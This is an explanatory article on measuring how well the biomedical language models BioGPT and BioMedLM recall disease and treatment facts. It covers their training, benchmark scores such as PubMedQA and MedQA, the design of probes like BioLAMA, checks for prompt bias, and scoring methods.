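# How Reliable Are BioGPT and BioMedLM on Medical Facts? Testing What They Recall About Diseases and Treatments

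## What BioGPT and BioMedLM are, and what it means for them to recall a fact

BioGPT and BioMedLM are language models for biomedicine, both released in 2022. A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word is in a given text. It writes by choosing a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. Unlike ChatGPT and similar systems, these two models were trained almost entirely on biomedical research papers. They are also smaller than those systems, modest in size for 2022 and very small by the standards of 2026. Both produce text that reads like a medical abstract but is often wrong.

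Researchers at Microsoft and Peking University built BioGPT. *BioGPT* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 347 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that encode what a model has learned. The researchers downloaded every entry from before 2021 in PubMed, the main public index of biomedical literature, removed those without an abstract, and trained the model on the titles and abstracts of the remaining 15 million. The parameters started as random values rather than coming from a model that had already learned general English. A larger version, BioGPT-Large, has 1.5 billion parameters.

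Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) developed BioMedLM with the company MosaicML and announced it in December 2022 (Stanford CRFM, 2022). It was originally called PubMedGPT, and some early results still use that name. According to *BioMedLM* (Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues, 2024), the model has 2.7 billion parameters, nearly eight times as many as BioGPT, and its training text included full articles as well as abstracts. The text contained 34.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model was trained on it 8.67 times over. The team had been unsure whether so many repetitions would help, but the model's predictions kept improving until the end of training.

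| | BioGPT | BioMedLM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 347 million | 2.7 billion |
| Training text | 15 million PubMed titles and abstracts | PubMed abstracts and full articles |
| Tokens processed in training | about 105 billion | about 300 billion |
| Layers | 24 | 32 |
| Vocabulary | 42,384 tokens | 28,896 tokens |

Both models follow the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019. GPT-2 is a Transformer, a stack of layers in which each token's internal representation draws on the tokens before it. The word predicted at the end of a sentence can therefore depend on a disease named at its start. The last layer gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

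### Why their makers wanted small, open models

Luo and colleagues wanted a biomedical model that could generate text. Existing biomedical models, such as BioBERT and PubMedBERT, were good at labelling and classifying text but poorly suited to generating it. General models that could generate text, such as GPT-3, had done badly on biomedical tasks.

Bolton and colleagues make a broader case against large commercial systems such as GPT-4, which are expensive to train and use. These systems run on the vendor's computers, so a hospital must send patient data over the internet, which conflicts with the privacy requirements of US health law. The vendor can also withdraw the model at any time, and it keeps the training data secret. BioMedLM, by contrast, runs on a laptop and can be trained further on a single data-centre graphics processor, and anyone can look up what it was trained on.

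Most of these are reasons to prefer a model that users can run themselves, and they don't affect whether its answers are right. The exception, at least for a tester, is documented training data, which makes it possible to check whether the model was trained on a given fact.

The privacy argument is still current. Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026) repeat it in *MedPsy* for medical models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters that run on laptops and phones, though these were built from general-purpose models, which are trained on text of all kinds. In 2026 research, BioGPT and BioMedLM appear mostly as baselines, older systems used to measure new ones. Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use both this way in *MedLLM*, and Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani (2026) compare BioGPT with GPT-5.1 on 150 queries in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge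 Graphs*. People also still download the older models. Microsoft's *BioGPT Large* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, for example, lists 2,331 downloads in a month.

### How next-token prediction works

Both models learned by a single exercise, predicting the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Luo and colleagues state the goal of training as a formula. In slightly simpler notation, training makes the following quantity $L$ as small as possible:

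$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T_k} -\ln P(w_{k,t} \mid w_{k,1}, \ldots, w_{k,t-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of training texts, $T_k$ is the number of tokens in text $k$, and $w_{k,t}$ is the token at position $t$ of that text. $P$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The logarithm turns each probability into a penalty, which is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the average penalty.

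Suppose an abstract contains the sentence "Type 1 diabetes requires lifelong treatment with insulin." If the model gives "insulin" a probability of 0.60 at the last position, the penalty is 0.51. If it gives only 0.05, the penalty is 3.00, and training adjusts the parameters to make "insulin" more likely after similar words. If another abstract has the same sentence but ends with the name of a useless drug, the penalty is calculated in the same way, and training makes that drug more likely.

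The penalty depends only on the printed text and the model's probabilities, not on whether a sentence is true. Over a whole collection, it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 70 of 100 otherwise identical passages say that a drug reduced mortality and 30 say that it did not, the model minimizes the penalty by assigning probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, even if the 30 describe the larger and better trials.

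Learning to predict medical text indirectly teaches a model a good deal of medicine, because the next word often depends on a fact. *PretrainRL* (2026) makes this point about language models in general. It adds that models also absorb how unevenly texts mention different facts, and it counts this imbalance as a primary source of hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported.

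In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that the training objective leads to errors even when every sentence in the training text is correct. They show that a model produces false output at a rate at least about twice its error rate on an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model can't reliably make that judgment unless the training text contains the fact. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the trained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but training discourages this because such a model would be useless at predicting text.

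It is less clear how far this applies to medicine, because many medical facts do follow patterns. For example, drugs whose names end in "-pril" generally lower blood pressure. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier proof, also finds no statistical reason for a model to get facts wrong when they appear more than once in its training data. The standard treatment of a common disease appears in PubMed thousands of times. If a model gets that treatment wrong, the cause must be something other than rarity, perhaps too few parameters or what the papers say about the treatment.

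### A vocabulary of medical words

Before training, a model's developers fix its list of tokens. Both teams used the usual method, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs together, until the list reaches a set length. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. GPT-2's list came from general web text, and it splits "thrombin", a protein in blood clotting, into "th", "rom" and "bin". What the model learns about thrombin is therefore spread over fragments that also occur in unrelated words. To avoid this, both teams built their lists from PubMed text, and in BioMedLM "thrombin" is a single token.

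Bolton and colleagues tested how much the token list matters by training small versions of BioMedLM, with 125 million parameters, that differed only in that list. They tested these models on MedQA, a set of four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Averaged over five training runs, the better token list raised accuracy from 33.05 to 34.98 percent, or about 25 more correct answers out of 1,273. Both scores are not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The gain may be larger or smaller in the full BioMedLM, which is more than 20 times the size of the test models. A better token list makes facts easier for a model to store but does not supply the facts themselves.

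### What research papers leave out, and what they mix together

Researchers write for colleagues and leave out what those colleagues already know. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes the general tendency, known as reporting bias, for people to presuppose shared knowledge and write about the unusual. Someone writing an abstract on a new migraine drug has little reason to mention that migraine causes headaches. If a model learns only from such abstracts, its training data may mention a rare complication more often than a common symptom.

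A model's size seems to affect how much it exaggerates the bias in its training text. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked language models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier studies had found that smaller models, including GPT-2, exaggerate this bias, and Liu and colleagues found that very large models can partly overcome it. BioGPT and BioMedLM are much closer in size to GPT-2 than to the very large models, though results about colours are only indirect evidence about diseases.

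The training text is also narrow in style. Rahman and colleagues collected medical passages from the general web for their own model because, they say, PubMed is mostly abstract-style writing and has too little text that explains things or answers questions. A question in a patient's own words resembles very little of the text that BioGPT and BioMedLM were trained to continue.

Papers also state hypotheses alongside findings. An abstract may open with the aim of testing whether a drug prevents strokes and close by reporting that it does not, and the training formula gives every token in both sentences the same weight. Many other results are inconclusive. For *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 16,501 systematic reviews from the Cochrane Collaboration, each of which pools the evidence on one medical question. They used a language model to sort the conclusions, with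 about 92 percent accuracy on a sample they checked by hand. The evidence supported 6,499 of the claims under review, refuted 3,124, and was insufficient to judge the other 6,878, or about 42 percent. All of these reviews name a treatment and a condition close together, so a model that has learned mainly which words occur together has a poor basis for telling whether a treatment works for a condition or was only tried for it.

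Superseded claims stay in the literature alongside current ones. In the same collection, Cochrane reviewers revisited 1,535 questions at least once and changed their verdict on 512 of them, or a third. For example, a 2011 review concluded that it was still unclear whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. Its 2019 successor concluded that they may, though the benefit could be small, and both reviews are in PubMed. Older reviews also tend to be mentioned more often, because later papers and websites have had longer to repeat them. Vladika and colleagues confirmed this pattern by counting mentions in the public training text of another model, OLMo.

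Eight models released between 2023 and early 2025 then answered the 512 questions and gave the outdated verdict 32 to 41 percent of the time. Two had extra training on biomedical papers but did no better than the rest, at about 37 percent. BioGPT and BioMedLM were not among the eight.

Models can recall newer medical knowledge better than older knowledge. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that when newer models were tested on clinical guidelines, their accuracy on superseded versions was only 25 to 54 percent of their accuracy on current ones. Which version a model recalls better probably depends on the model and on how widely the change was publicized. BioGPT and BioMedLM are more firmly limited by the dates of their training text. BioGPT's stops at the end of 2020, and BioMedLM's cannot contain anything later than November 2022.

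### Recall, reading and fine-tuning

A model recalls a fact when it produces the fact from what it learned in training, without being given a source text. (In statistics, "recall" instead means the share of correct items that a search finds.) Neither model contains a list of facts to look up. BioGPT recalls the treatment of type 1 diabetes if, after a prompt (text for the model to continue or answer) such as "Type 1 diabetes is treated with", it gives "insulin" a higher probability than the alternatives.

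Recall therefore comes in degrees and can change with the wording of the prompt. Luo and colleagues had BioGPT generate text by beam search, keeping the five most probable partial continuations at each step and outputting the best one at the end. The output doesn't show how probable each word was, so a drug name the model gave a probability of 0.4 looks the same as one it gave 0.99.

Finding a fact in a prompt is a different ability from recalling it. In one of BioGPT's tasks, the prompt contains a document about the painkiller dextropropoxyphene, and the model has to state that the drug inhibits a certain opioid receptor. The document contains the answer, so a model could get it right without already knowing anything about the drug. All the scores that Luo and colleagues report for BioGPT come from tasks in which the prompt includes the relevant text. They also printed examples of what BioGPT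 wrote without a source, as a sign of its fluency, but did not score them.

A language model can get better at predicting medical text without recalling more medical facts. Rahman and colleagues showed this by continuing to train a model of 100 million parameters on medical text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which it is still choosing, fell from 27.3 to 13.6, a large improvement in predicting medical prose. Over nearly the same stretch of training, its accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams, stayed between 26.5 and 27.1 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The model is less than a third the size of BioGPT, and larger models do store more, but the result is still a reason not to take good medical prose as a sign of medical knowledge.

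The version of the model tested also matters. A base model has learned only to predict the next token. Fine-tuning means training it further on examples of one task. The base version of BioMedLM learned to continue PubMed articles, and Bolton and colleagues describe it as "not well suited for question response". If asked how to treat heel pain, it may well continue with background or a study aim, as a paper would. Stanford CRFM's *Model Card for BioMedLM 2.7B* recommends fine-tuning the model for question answering and limits text generation to research.

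Bolton and colleagues fine-tuned BioMedLM in several ways. For multiple-choice exams, they added a small component that scores each answer option, and the model picks the highest-scoring option without generating text. For patients' questions, they trained it on question-and-answer pairs from health websites and Wikipedia, and this version writes paragraphs. A correct answer from it may come from PubMed or from the fine-tuning pairs, and readers can't tell which from the answer alone. The exam version has a similar problem, because the 182,822 MedMCQA training questions also contain a fair amount of medical information. A high exam score for fine-tuned BioMedLM is therefore weak evidence about what the base model would write if prompted with the name of a disease.

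## Choosing a test that measures recall

BioGPT and BioMedLM are known for a few test scores, most of which measure something other than recall. Some of the tests give the model a text from which it can work out the answer, while others give it no source text but offer four answers to choose from. All the scores in the table below come from fine-tuned models rather than base models.

| Test | BioGPT | BioMedLM | What the model receives | How it answers |
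|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 78.2% (BioGPT-Large: 81.0%) | 74.4% | Question and abstract without its conclusion | Yes, no or maybe |
| BioASQ | – | 95.7% | Question and passages from papers | Yes or no |
| MedQA | – | 50.3% (54.7% with extra training questions) | Patient case and question | One of four options |
| MedMCQA | – | 57.3% | Question | One of four options |
| Chemicals and diseases (BC5CDR) | F1 of 44.98% | – | Document | List of related pairs |
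| Drug interactions (DDI) | F1 of 40.76% | – | Document | List of related pairs |
| Drugs and their targets (KD-DTI) | F1 of 38.42% | – | Document | List of related pairs |
| Microbes and diseases | F1 of 72.6% | F1 of 80.4% | Sentence and question | One of four labels |

### PubMedQA and the claim of human parity

The strongest claims about BioGPT are based on PubMedQA, a test that Jin, Dhingra and Liu (2019) built from PubMed abstracts. Each item gives the model a research question, such as "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?", and the abstract of the paper that investigated it, with the conclusion removed. The model has to answer yes, no or maybe.

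PubMedQA is an open-book test. It supplies the passage containing the answer, so it measures reading more than recall. In an example printed by Bolton and colleagues, the question is whether a certain inflammation of the placenta, visible under the microscope, corresponds to signs of infection in the mother. The abstract supplied with it reports that mothers with the inflammation had higher white blood cell counts (p = 0.018) and were more likely to show at least one clinical sign of infection (p = 0.019). A reader who had never heard of the condition could infer that the answer is yes.

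A result from Luo and colleagues supports this. They fine-tuned a medium-sized GPT-2, a general-purpose model, in the same way as BioGPT. It scored 75.0 percent, only 16 questions out of 500 behind BioGPT and slightly ahead of BioMedLM. If the test depended heavily on remembered medicine, a model trained on general web text should have done much worse. The evidence is mixed, though, because another general-purpose model, GPT-Neo, scored only 66.1 percent when Bolton and colleagues fine-tuned it.

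In January 2023 Microsoft announced that BioGPT had reached "human parity". Clinical Trials Arena linked the claim to PubMedQA, on which BioGPT-Large scored 81 percent and a single human annotator 78 percent. The human figure matches the "single human performance" of 78.0 percent that Jin and colleagues report, but it is one person's score on a reading task and doesn't measure what doctors or researchers know.

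The difference is also small. On 500 questions, three percentage points amount to 15 answers. The standard error of BioGPT-Large's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{500}} \approx 0.0175,$$

which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 77.6 to 84.4 percent. The human score lies inside it. BioGPT-Large had additional practice as well. According to Bolton and colleagues, its training included the extra items that come with PubMedQA. Besides 1,000 questions labelled by experts, the dataset contains 61,200 unlabelled questions and 211,300 that its makers generated automatically.

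Removing the abstract would make PubMedQA a closed-book test. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) describes such a variant, with 500 questions, for testing whether a system can find the evidence it needs. A model that can't search would have to answer from memory. But always choosing the most common answer scores 55.2 percent, so a result of 60 percent would show very little knowledge.

Both models probably saw many of PubMedQA's abstracts in training, with their conclusions intact, because the dataset dates from 2019 and the training text of both models extends beyond that year. A correct answer could then reflect recall of one paper's conclusion, which may differ from current medical consensus. This overlap could also have slightly raised the ordinary PubMedQA scores.

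BioASQ has the same open-book design. BioMedLM scored 95.7 percent on 140 yes-or-no questions, each with relevant passages attached. On both tests, Bolton and colleagues first placed the question before the passage. Scores rose significantly when they rearranged the parts and marked them with special tokens, even though these changes added no medical information.

### Exam questions

MedQA and MedMCQA come closer to measuring recall, because the prompt contains no source text. One MedQA question describes a 45-year-old woman with a fever and severe pain under the right ribs, and asks whether to order an ultrasound, a CT scan, an MRI or an X-ray first. The model must recognize that her symptoms suggest gallbladder disease and recall that doctors usually check for it first with an ultrasound.

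BioMedLM answered 50.3 percent of the MedQA questions correctly. It reached 54.7 percent after Bolton and colleagues added the MedMCQA training questions to its fine-tuning, and it scored 57.3 percent on MedMCQA. They also tested it on parts of MMLU, a collection of exams in many subjects, where its scores ranged from 59.6 percent in clinical knowledge to 69.0 percent in medical genetics. Their paper is inconsistent about two of these figures. It gives the higher MedQA score as 54.7 percent in a table and 54.1 percent in the text, and it describes the MedMCQA score as a test result in one place and a development-set result in another. Developers often use a development set to choose a model's settings, which can make scores on it slightly too high.

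Some of the correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. With four options, its accuracy $a$ will be

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{4a-1}{3}.$$

BioMedLM's score of 50.3 percent on MedQA gives a $k$ of about 34 percent. A score of 54.7 percent gives 40 percent, and the 57.3 percent on MedMCQA gives 43 percent. The share of answers the model recalls outright may be lower still, because a model that can rule out two of the four options will guess correctly half the time.

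Choosing an answer is also easier than producing one. BioMedLM did several percentage points better when a component that Bolton and colleagues added scored the four options than when the model generated its answer. A model may rank ultrasound above three alternatives but write something else when it has no options to compare.

The extra MedMCQA questions raised BioMedLM's MedQA score by 4.4 points, or about 56 more correct answers. The higher score doesn't establish whether the model learned new facts from the extra questions or got better at applying what it already knew. Luo and colleagues report no exam results for BioGPT, so it lacks even this indirect evidence of recall.

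### Relation extraction

Luo and colleagues gave more attention to relation extraction, the task of finding in a supplied text which entities are related and how. BioGPT reads a document and writes out the related pairs it finds, for example that a certain drug inhibits a certain receptor. The usual score is F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the listed pairs that are correct, with statistical recall $R$, the share of the correct pairs that the model listed:

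$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

On BC5CDR, a set of documents about chemicals and related diseases, BioGPT had a precision of 49.4 percent and a statistical recall of 41.3 percent, for an F1 of 44.98 percent. About half of the pairs it listed were wrong, and it missed almost 59 percent of the pairs it should have found. Even these scores were better than those of the other systems in the comparison, partly because the task is hard. The model has to identify both names in raw text and the link between them.

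These scores are useful to someone who wants to turn papers into database entries, but they are a poor measure of what a model remembers, because the answers are in the document. They also depend on the format of the answer. When Luo and colleagues had BioGPT write its answers as ordinary sentences instead of strings of special symbols, F1 rose from 42.85 to 44.98 percent on BC5CDR and from 38.60 to 40.76 percent on drug interactions.

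*Leveraging pre-trained language models for mining microbiome-disease relationships* (Karkera, Acharya and Palaniappan, 2023) compared BioGPT and BioMedLM directly on 1,100 sentences about microbes and diseases. Each model received a sentence and a question about how the microbe and disease were related, and had to label the relationship as positive, negative, present but unspecified, or absent. After fine-tuning, BioMedLM reached an F1 of 80.4 percent and BioGPT 72.6 percent. BioMedLM's lead is considerable, but the answer was again in the sentence. The size of the BioGPT version is also unclear. The paper gives it 1.5 billion parameters, which is the size of BioGPT-Large.

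Their study also shows why a tester should inspect the answer key. Two researchers reread the 258 sentences that the original dataset labelled as showing no relationship and found that 178 had the wrong label, so a model would have lost marks for answering those correctly.

### Why a base model needs an unfinished sentence

Karkera and colleagues also tried BioGPT and BioMedLM without fine-tuning. Neither produced sensible output, even when the prompt included two worked examples for each label. GPT-3 answered with the labels, but its F1 was only 50 percent without examples and 56 percent with them.

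He, Wang and colleagues (2023) used *MedEval*, a set of tasks based on radiology reports, to measure how often this happens. In one task, the model has to label a sentence "normal" or "abnormal". He and colleagues counted an output as usable if it gave a relevant prediction, for instance by containing exactly one of those two words.

| BioMedLM's usable outputs | Single sentences | Whole reports |
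|---|---|---|
| No examples in the prompt | 40% | 1% |
| Examples in the prompt | 92% | 85% |

The unusable outputs repeat text from the prompt. When asked to label the sentence "median sternotomy wires appear intact", BioMedLM repeated the sentence. When asked to judge 14 possible findings in a chest report, it copied the names of the findings without judging any of them. This is expected of a base model, which continues text instead of following instructions. The examples help because they establish a pattern, such as a sentence followed by a label, and the model produces an answer by continuing it.

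Unusable output can distort accuracy scores. Given no examples, BioMedLM averaged about 50 percent accuracy on MedEval's sentence-labelling tasks, though only 40 percent of its outputs were usable. He et al. therefore can't have counted every unusable output as an error. A test report should give the usable-output rate next to the accuracy and explain how the tester scored the unusable outputs.

Examples also lengthen the prompt. BioMedLM can process only 1,024 tokens at a time, and prompts with several full reports often exceeded that. He and colleagues tried splitting the prompts, which produced more stray text, and dropping the cases that were too long, which made the results less stable. Prompts about single facts are short enough to avoid this problem.

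The simplest way to test recall is to have the model complete a sentence instead of answering a question, since it was built to continue text. The tester can supply "The standard treatment for patients with influenza is a drug such as", which is most likely to be followed by the name of a drug. If the model names a wrong drug, the tester can be more confident that it lacks the fact and did not just misunderstand the task.

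### Building a probe

Probing applies this idea to many facts at once. It turns knowledge triples, which are facts written as subject, relation and object, into prompts with one part missing and checks whether a model supplies that part. *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) introduced BioLAMA, the best-documented biomedical example, built from about 49,000 triples covering 36 relations.

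**Triples are best taken from a curated source.** Sung and colleagues used three: the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database (CTD), which covers chemicals, genes and diseases; the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which combines many medical vocabularies; and Wikidata, a public database on all subjects. They left out the CTD links that a computer had inferred. SNOMED CT, a terminology for health records, is also useful because it arranges diseases in a hierarchy, so a tester can see whether an answer is merely broader or narrower than the expected one. The version of the source matters too, because BioGPT's training text ends in 2020 and a question about a treatment approved in 2023 would measure how recent that text is rather than what the model recalls from it.

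**A good test leaves out items that are too easy or that distort the score.** Sung and colleagues discarded triples in which the subject contains the object, such as "iron deficiency" and "iron", because a model can solve these by copying. They limited how often the most frequent objects could appear within a relation, so that a model would gain less by repeating a common answer. They also merged triples with the same subject and relation, so that a model gets credit for naming any correct object, such as any one of the symptoms of COVID-19.

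Each relation needs a template, which is a sentence with one gap for the subject and another for the object. Sung and colleagues wrote several for each relation with help from domain experts, and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of triples. But some of their templates don't match the relation. For the UMLS relation "may treat", the template is "The most widely used drug for preventing [X] is [Y]." Many drugs that treat a disease do not prevent it, and only one can be the most widely used. A model could complete this sentence truthfully and be marked wrong, so someone with medical training should compare every template with the database's definition of the relation.

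BioGPT and BioMedLM process text from left to right, so the gap for the object has to come at the end of the prompt. A BioLAMA template such as "[Y] causes [X]" won't work, because the model would have to predict the cause [Y] before the disease [X] appeared. The tester can reverse it to "[X] is caused by". If words follow the gap, as in "[X] binds to [Y] protein", the tester has to end the prompt before the gap.

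**A recall test works better with synonyms for both the subject and the object.** Object synonyms let the scorer accept a correct answer that uses a brand name or a different spelling. Repeating a question with subject synonyms shows whether the model still gives the answer when the disease appears under another name. UMLS is a convenient source of both.

**Put the prompts to the model.** The tester can let the model write freely and read off the first name it produces, or can calculate how probable the model finds each name on a list. For an object $o$ that consists of $m$ tokens, the probability after prompt $q$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, or in logarithms

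$$\ln P(o \mid q) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln P(o_i \mid q, o_1, \ldots, o_{i-1}).$$

Every additional token lowers the total, so long names are at a disadvantage unless the tester divides by $m$. This matters in biomedicine because the objects in BioLAMA average 4.5 tokens. Using a fixed list of answers also turns the probe into a multiple-choice test. Sung and colleagues let their models produce any name and expected that a fixed list would have raised the scores.

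Yes-or-no questions are a poor way to measure recall, because a model that tends to answer yes can appear to know true facts that it doesn't. Bolton and colleagues mention a test of whether two proteins interact in which BioGPT-Large and some larger models produced more false positives than BioMedLM, possibly because those models leaned toward answering yes.

BioLAMA compares the model's answers with the database. It counts how often the first answer is correct, and how often at least one of the first five is. The second measure suits relations with many correct objects. Both measures depend on matching names, so an expert may need to judge answers that are close but not identical.

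### One triple, from database row to score

Influenza is a convenient example because Sung and colleagues print Bio-LM's answers for it. Bio-LM is an earlier model trained on biomedical papers.

1. **Database row.** Wikidata has a relation called "drug used for treatment". Suppose its entry for influenza lists oseltamivir, zanamivir and peramivir, all of which are antiviral drugs. The merged triple is then "influenza, drug used for treatment, {oseltamivir, zanamivir, peramivir}".
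2. **Template.** BioLAMA's template for this relation is "The standard treatment for patients with [X] is a drug such as [Y]."
3. **Synonyms.** The tester adds "flu" for the subject, and brand names such as Tamiflu (oseltamivir) and Relenza (zanamivir) for the objects.
4. **Prompt.** For BioGPT or BioMedLM, the prompt would be "The standard treatment for patients with influenza is a drug such as", followed by nothing.
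5. **Answers.** Bio-LM's first five were zanamivir, interferon, peramivir, "oseltamivir or peramivir" and doxycycline.
6. **Score.** Zanamivir is on the list, so the first answer is correct. The triple therefore earns full marks on both measures.

The full marks hide some weaknesses. Doxycycline is an antibiotic and does not act on viruses, but including it does not lower the score. The fourth answer, "oseltamivir or peramivir", names two correct drugs but would fail an exact comparison because no entry on the list matches it. If the first answer had been doxycycline and the fifth zanamivir, the top-five measure would still have counted the triple as correct. For treatments, where a wrong answer can do harm, a tester should record the wrong answers too.

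### How earlier models did on BioLAMA

Sung and colleagues tested three BERT-type models, which fill in a blank using the words on both sides of it. BERT learned from general text, while BioBERT and Bio-LM also learned from PubMed. The table shows the average percentage of triples for which the model's first answer was correct, and the average percentage for which any of its first five answers was correct. "Learned prompts" replace the template's wording with numbers that a program adjusts, using training triples, until the model answers more accurately.

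| Model | Expert-written templates: first / top five | Learned prompts: first / top five |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.86 / 3.08 | 2.76 / 6.25 |
| BioBERT | 1.75 / 6.09 | 4.70 / 11.98 |
| Bio-LM | 5.72 / 14.03 | 7.28 / 18.51 |

Training on biomedical papers clearly helped, but even the best model, Bio-LM, had no correct answer in its top five for more than four-fifths of the triples. On the UMLS relations, Bio-LM with learned prompts gave a correct first answer 8.25 percent of the time, while giving the most common object for every subject would have been right 9.67 percent of the time. Bio-LM did better on average than a search tool that looks up related terms in PubMed, which scored 5.21 percent on first answers and 11.56 percent on the top five. But the search tool was better at finding drugs that treat a disease, with a correct drug in its top five for 47 percent of diseases, compared with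 40 percent for Bio-LM.

Sung and colleagues tested models from 2018 to 2020, not BioGPT or BioMedLM, which work differently. The older models' scores don't show how the newer ones would score, but what Sung and colleagues discovered about the answers applies to any probe.

### Checking that the subject matters

Bio-LM did best on the relation between diseases and their symptoms, where its first answer was correct 27.7 percent of the time. Sung and colleagues list its answers for four unrelated growths, and the first was always "headache" or "pain". When asked which disease a chemical raises the risk of, it answered "hypertension" first for vitamin K1, two unrelated antibiotics and a substance the body makes from a hormone. The sentence "[X] has symptoms such as" makes "pain" a likely answer whatever the disease, and that answer is often correct because pain is a symptom of many diseases.

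Prompt bias is the tendency for a model's answer to depend more on the template than on the subject. Sung and colleagues hid the subject and recorded the probability the model gave each object. They then put the subjects back and counted how often each object was the top answer. Pain, for example, might have a probability of 30 percent with the subject hidden and be the top answer for 20 of 100 diseases. They measured prompt bias as the correlation between these probabilities and counts, which was above 0.6 for all three language models. The correlation would be much lower for a model that took full account of the subject.

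A tester can run a similar check on BioGPT or BioMedLM by replacing the subject with an empty phrase such as "this disease". For each object $o$, subject $s$ and template, the useful quantity is

$$\Delta = \ln P(o \mid \text{template with } s) - \ln P(o \mid \text{template with "this disease"}).$$

Suppose a model gives oseltamivir a probability of 0.12 after the influenza prompt and 0.002 after the empty one. Naming the disease makes the drug 60 times as likely, and $\Delta$ is 4.1. Suppose it also gives "headache" a probability of 0.20 as a symptom of a rare brain tumour and 0.18 as a symptom of "this disease", so $\Delta$ is only 0.1. Both answers may be correct, but only the first is evidence that the model has linked the object to the disease. The empty phrase is not perfectly neutral, so it helps to try more than one.

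Testers can check recall by swapping the disease in the prompt, which doesn't require the model's probabilities. If the model names oseltamivir for influenza, the tester can put tuberculosis or migraine into the same sentence and see whether the answer changes. For a whole test, the tester can mark each answer against the key for a different, randomly chosen disease. If a model scores 25 percent with the right key and 20 percent with the shuffled one, most of its score comes from answers that fit many diseases.

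Consistent scores across synonyms can mislead unless the test also measures prompt bias. Sung and colleagues made ten versions of their test, each time replacing every subject with a random synonym, such as "joint inflammation" for "arthritis". BERT's scores varied least, but it also had the strongest prompt bias. Its consistency is therefore better explained by its answers depending little on the subject than by its recognizing the synonyms.

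### When a test requires fine-tuning

Some facts are hard to fit into a single sentence, so a tester may have to fine-tune the model for the task first. As with the exam scores, the model might learn the answers during fine-tuning. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Disease Knowledge* (Alghanmi, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2021) presents a test, DisKnE, that prevents this.

DisKnE gives the model a short description of a patient and the name of a disease, and the model decides whether the description implies the disease. For example, a patient taking two common cough and cold medicines might have a sinus disease. Alghanmi and colleagues sorted the items by the knowledge they require: linking symptoms, treatments, test results or procedures to a disease, or recognizing another name for it. They then made a separate training set for each disease and removed every item that mentioned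 the disease or one of its synonyms. If the fine-tuned model could still link a treatment to pneumonia, it must have learned about pneumonia before fine-tuning.

For each correct disease, Alghanmi and colleagues chose ten similar diseases as wrong answers, using SNOMED CT to exclude any that were broader or narrower terms for the correct one. When they used random diseases instead, the test became much easier. On items about test results, the F1 score of ClinicalBERT, a model trained partly on hospital notes, rose from 31 to 53 percent.

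Alghanmi and colleagues also tested how well a model could do without the patient's description. In an early version of DisKnE, which kept the original wording of the statements about the disease, ClinicalBERT scored 37 percent on test results with the description and 42 percent without it, because the wording gave away the answers. After they reduced each statement to the name of the disease, the score without the description fell to 17 percent, which showed that the leak had almost disappeared. A model that always answers yes would get an F1 of 16.7 percent, since it finds every true case but has a precision of 1/11 with ten false diseases for every true one.

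On this stricter test, all four BERT-type models scored above 70 percent at recognizing a disease under another name, but none exceeded 54 percent at linking treatments to diseases or 37 percent at linking test results to them. Scores also varied widely by disease. For treatments, every model scored 100 percent on urinary tract infection and no more than 19 percent on acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Some of these scores rest on as few as two true cases, so they are too uncertain to rank diseases by. BERT, the only model not specifically trained on biomedical text, did best at linking symptoms to diseases. Alghanmi and colleagues suggest that the encyclopedia articles in its training text describe symptoms more often than research papers do. BioGPT and BioMedLM were trained only on research papers, so a test of either model should report symptoms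 and treatments separately.

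## Scoring the answers

A probe like the influenza example produces hundreds of short answers, and the tester has to decide how to mark them. There are four common scorers: a program that looks for the exact expected name, a program that also accepts synonyms, a medical expert, and another language model. With the same answer key as before (oseltamivir, zanamivir and peramivir), the first three scorers would mark these invented answers differently:

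| Model's answer | Exact match | Listed name or synonym anywhere in the answer | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| oseltamivir | Right | Right | Right |
| Tamiflu | Wrong | Right | Right |
| a neuraminidase inhibitor | Wrong | Wrong | True, but names no drug |
| oseltamivir, an antibiotic | Wrong | Right | Right drug, false description |
| doxycycline rather than oseltamivir | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

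### Exact match and synonym lists

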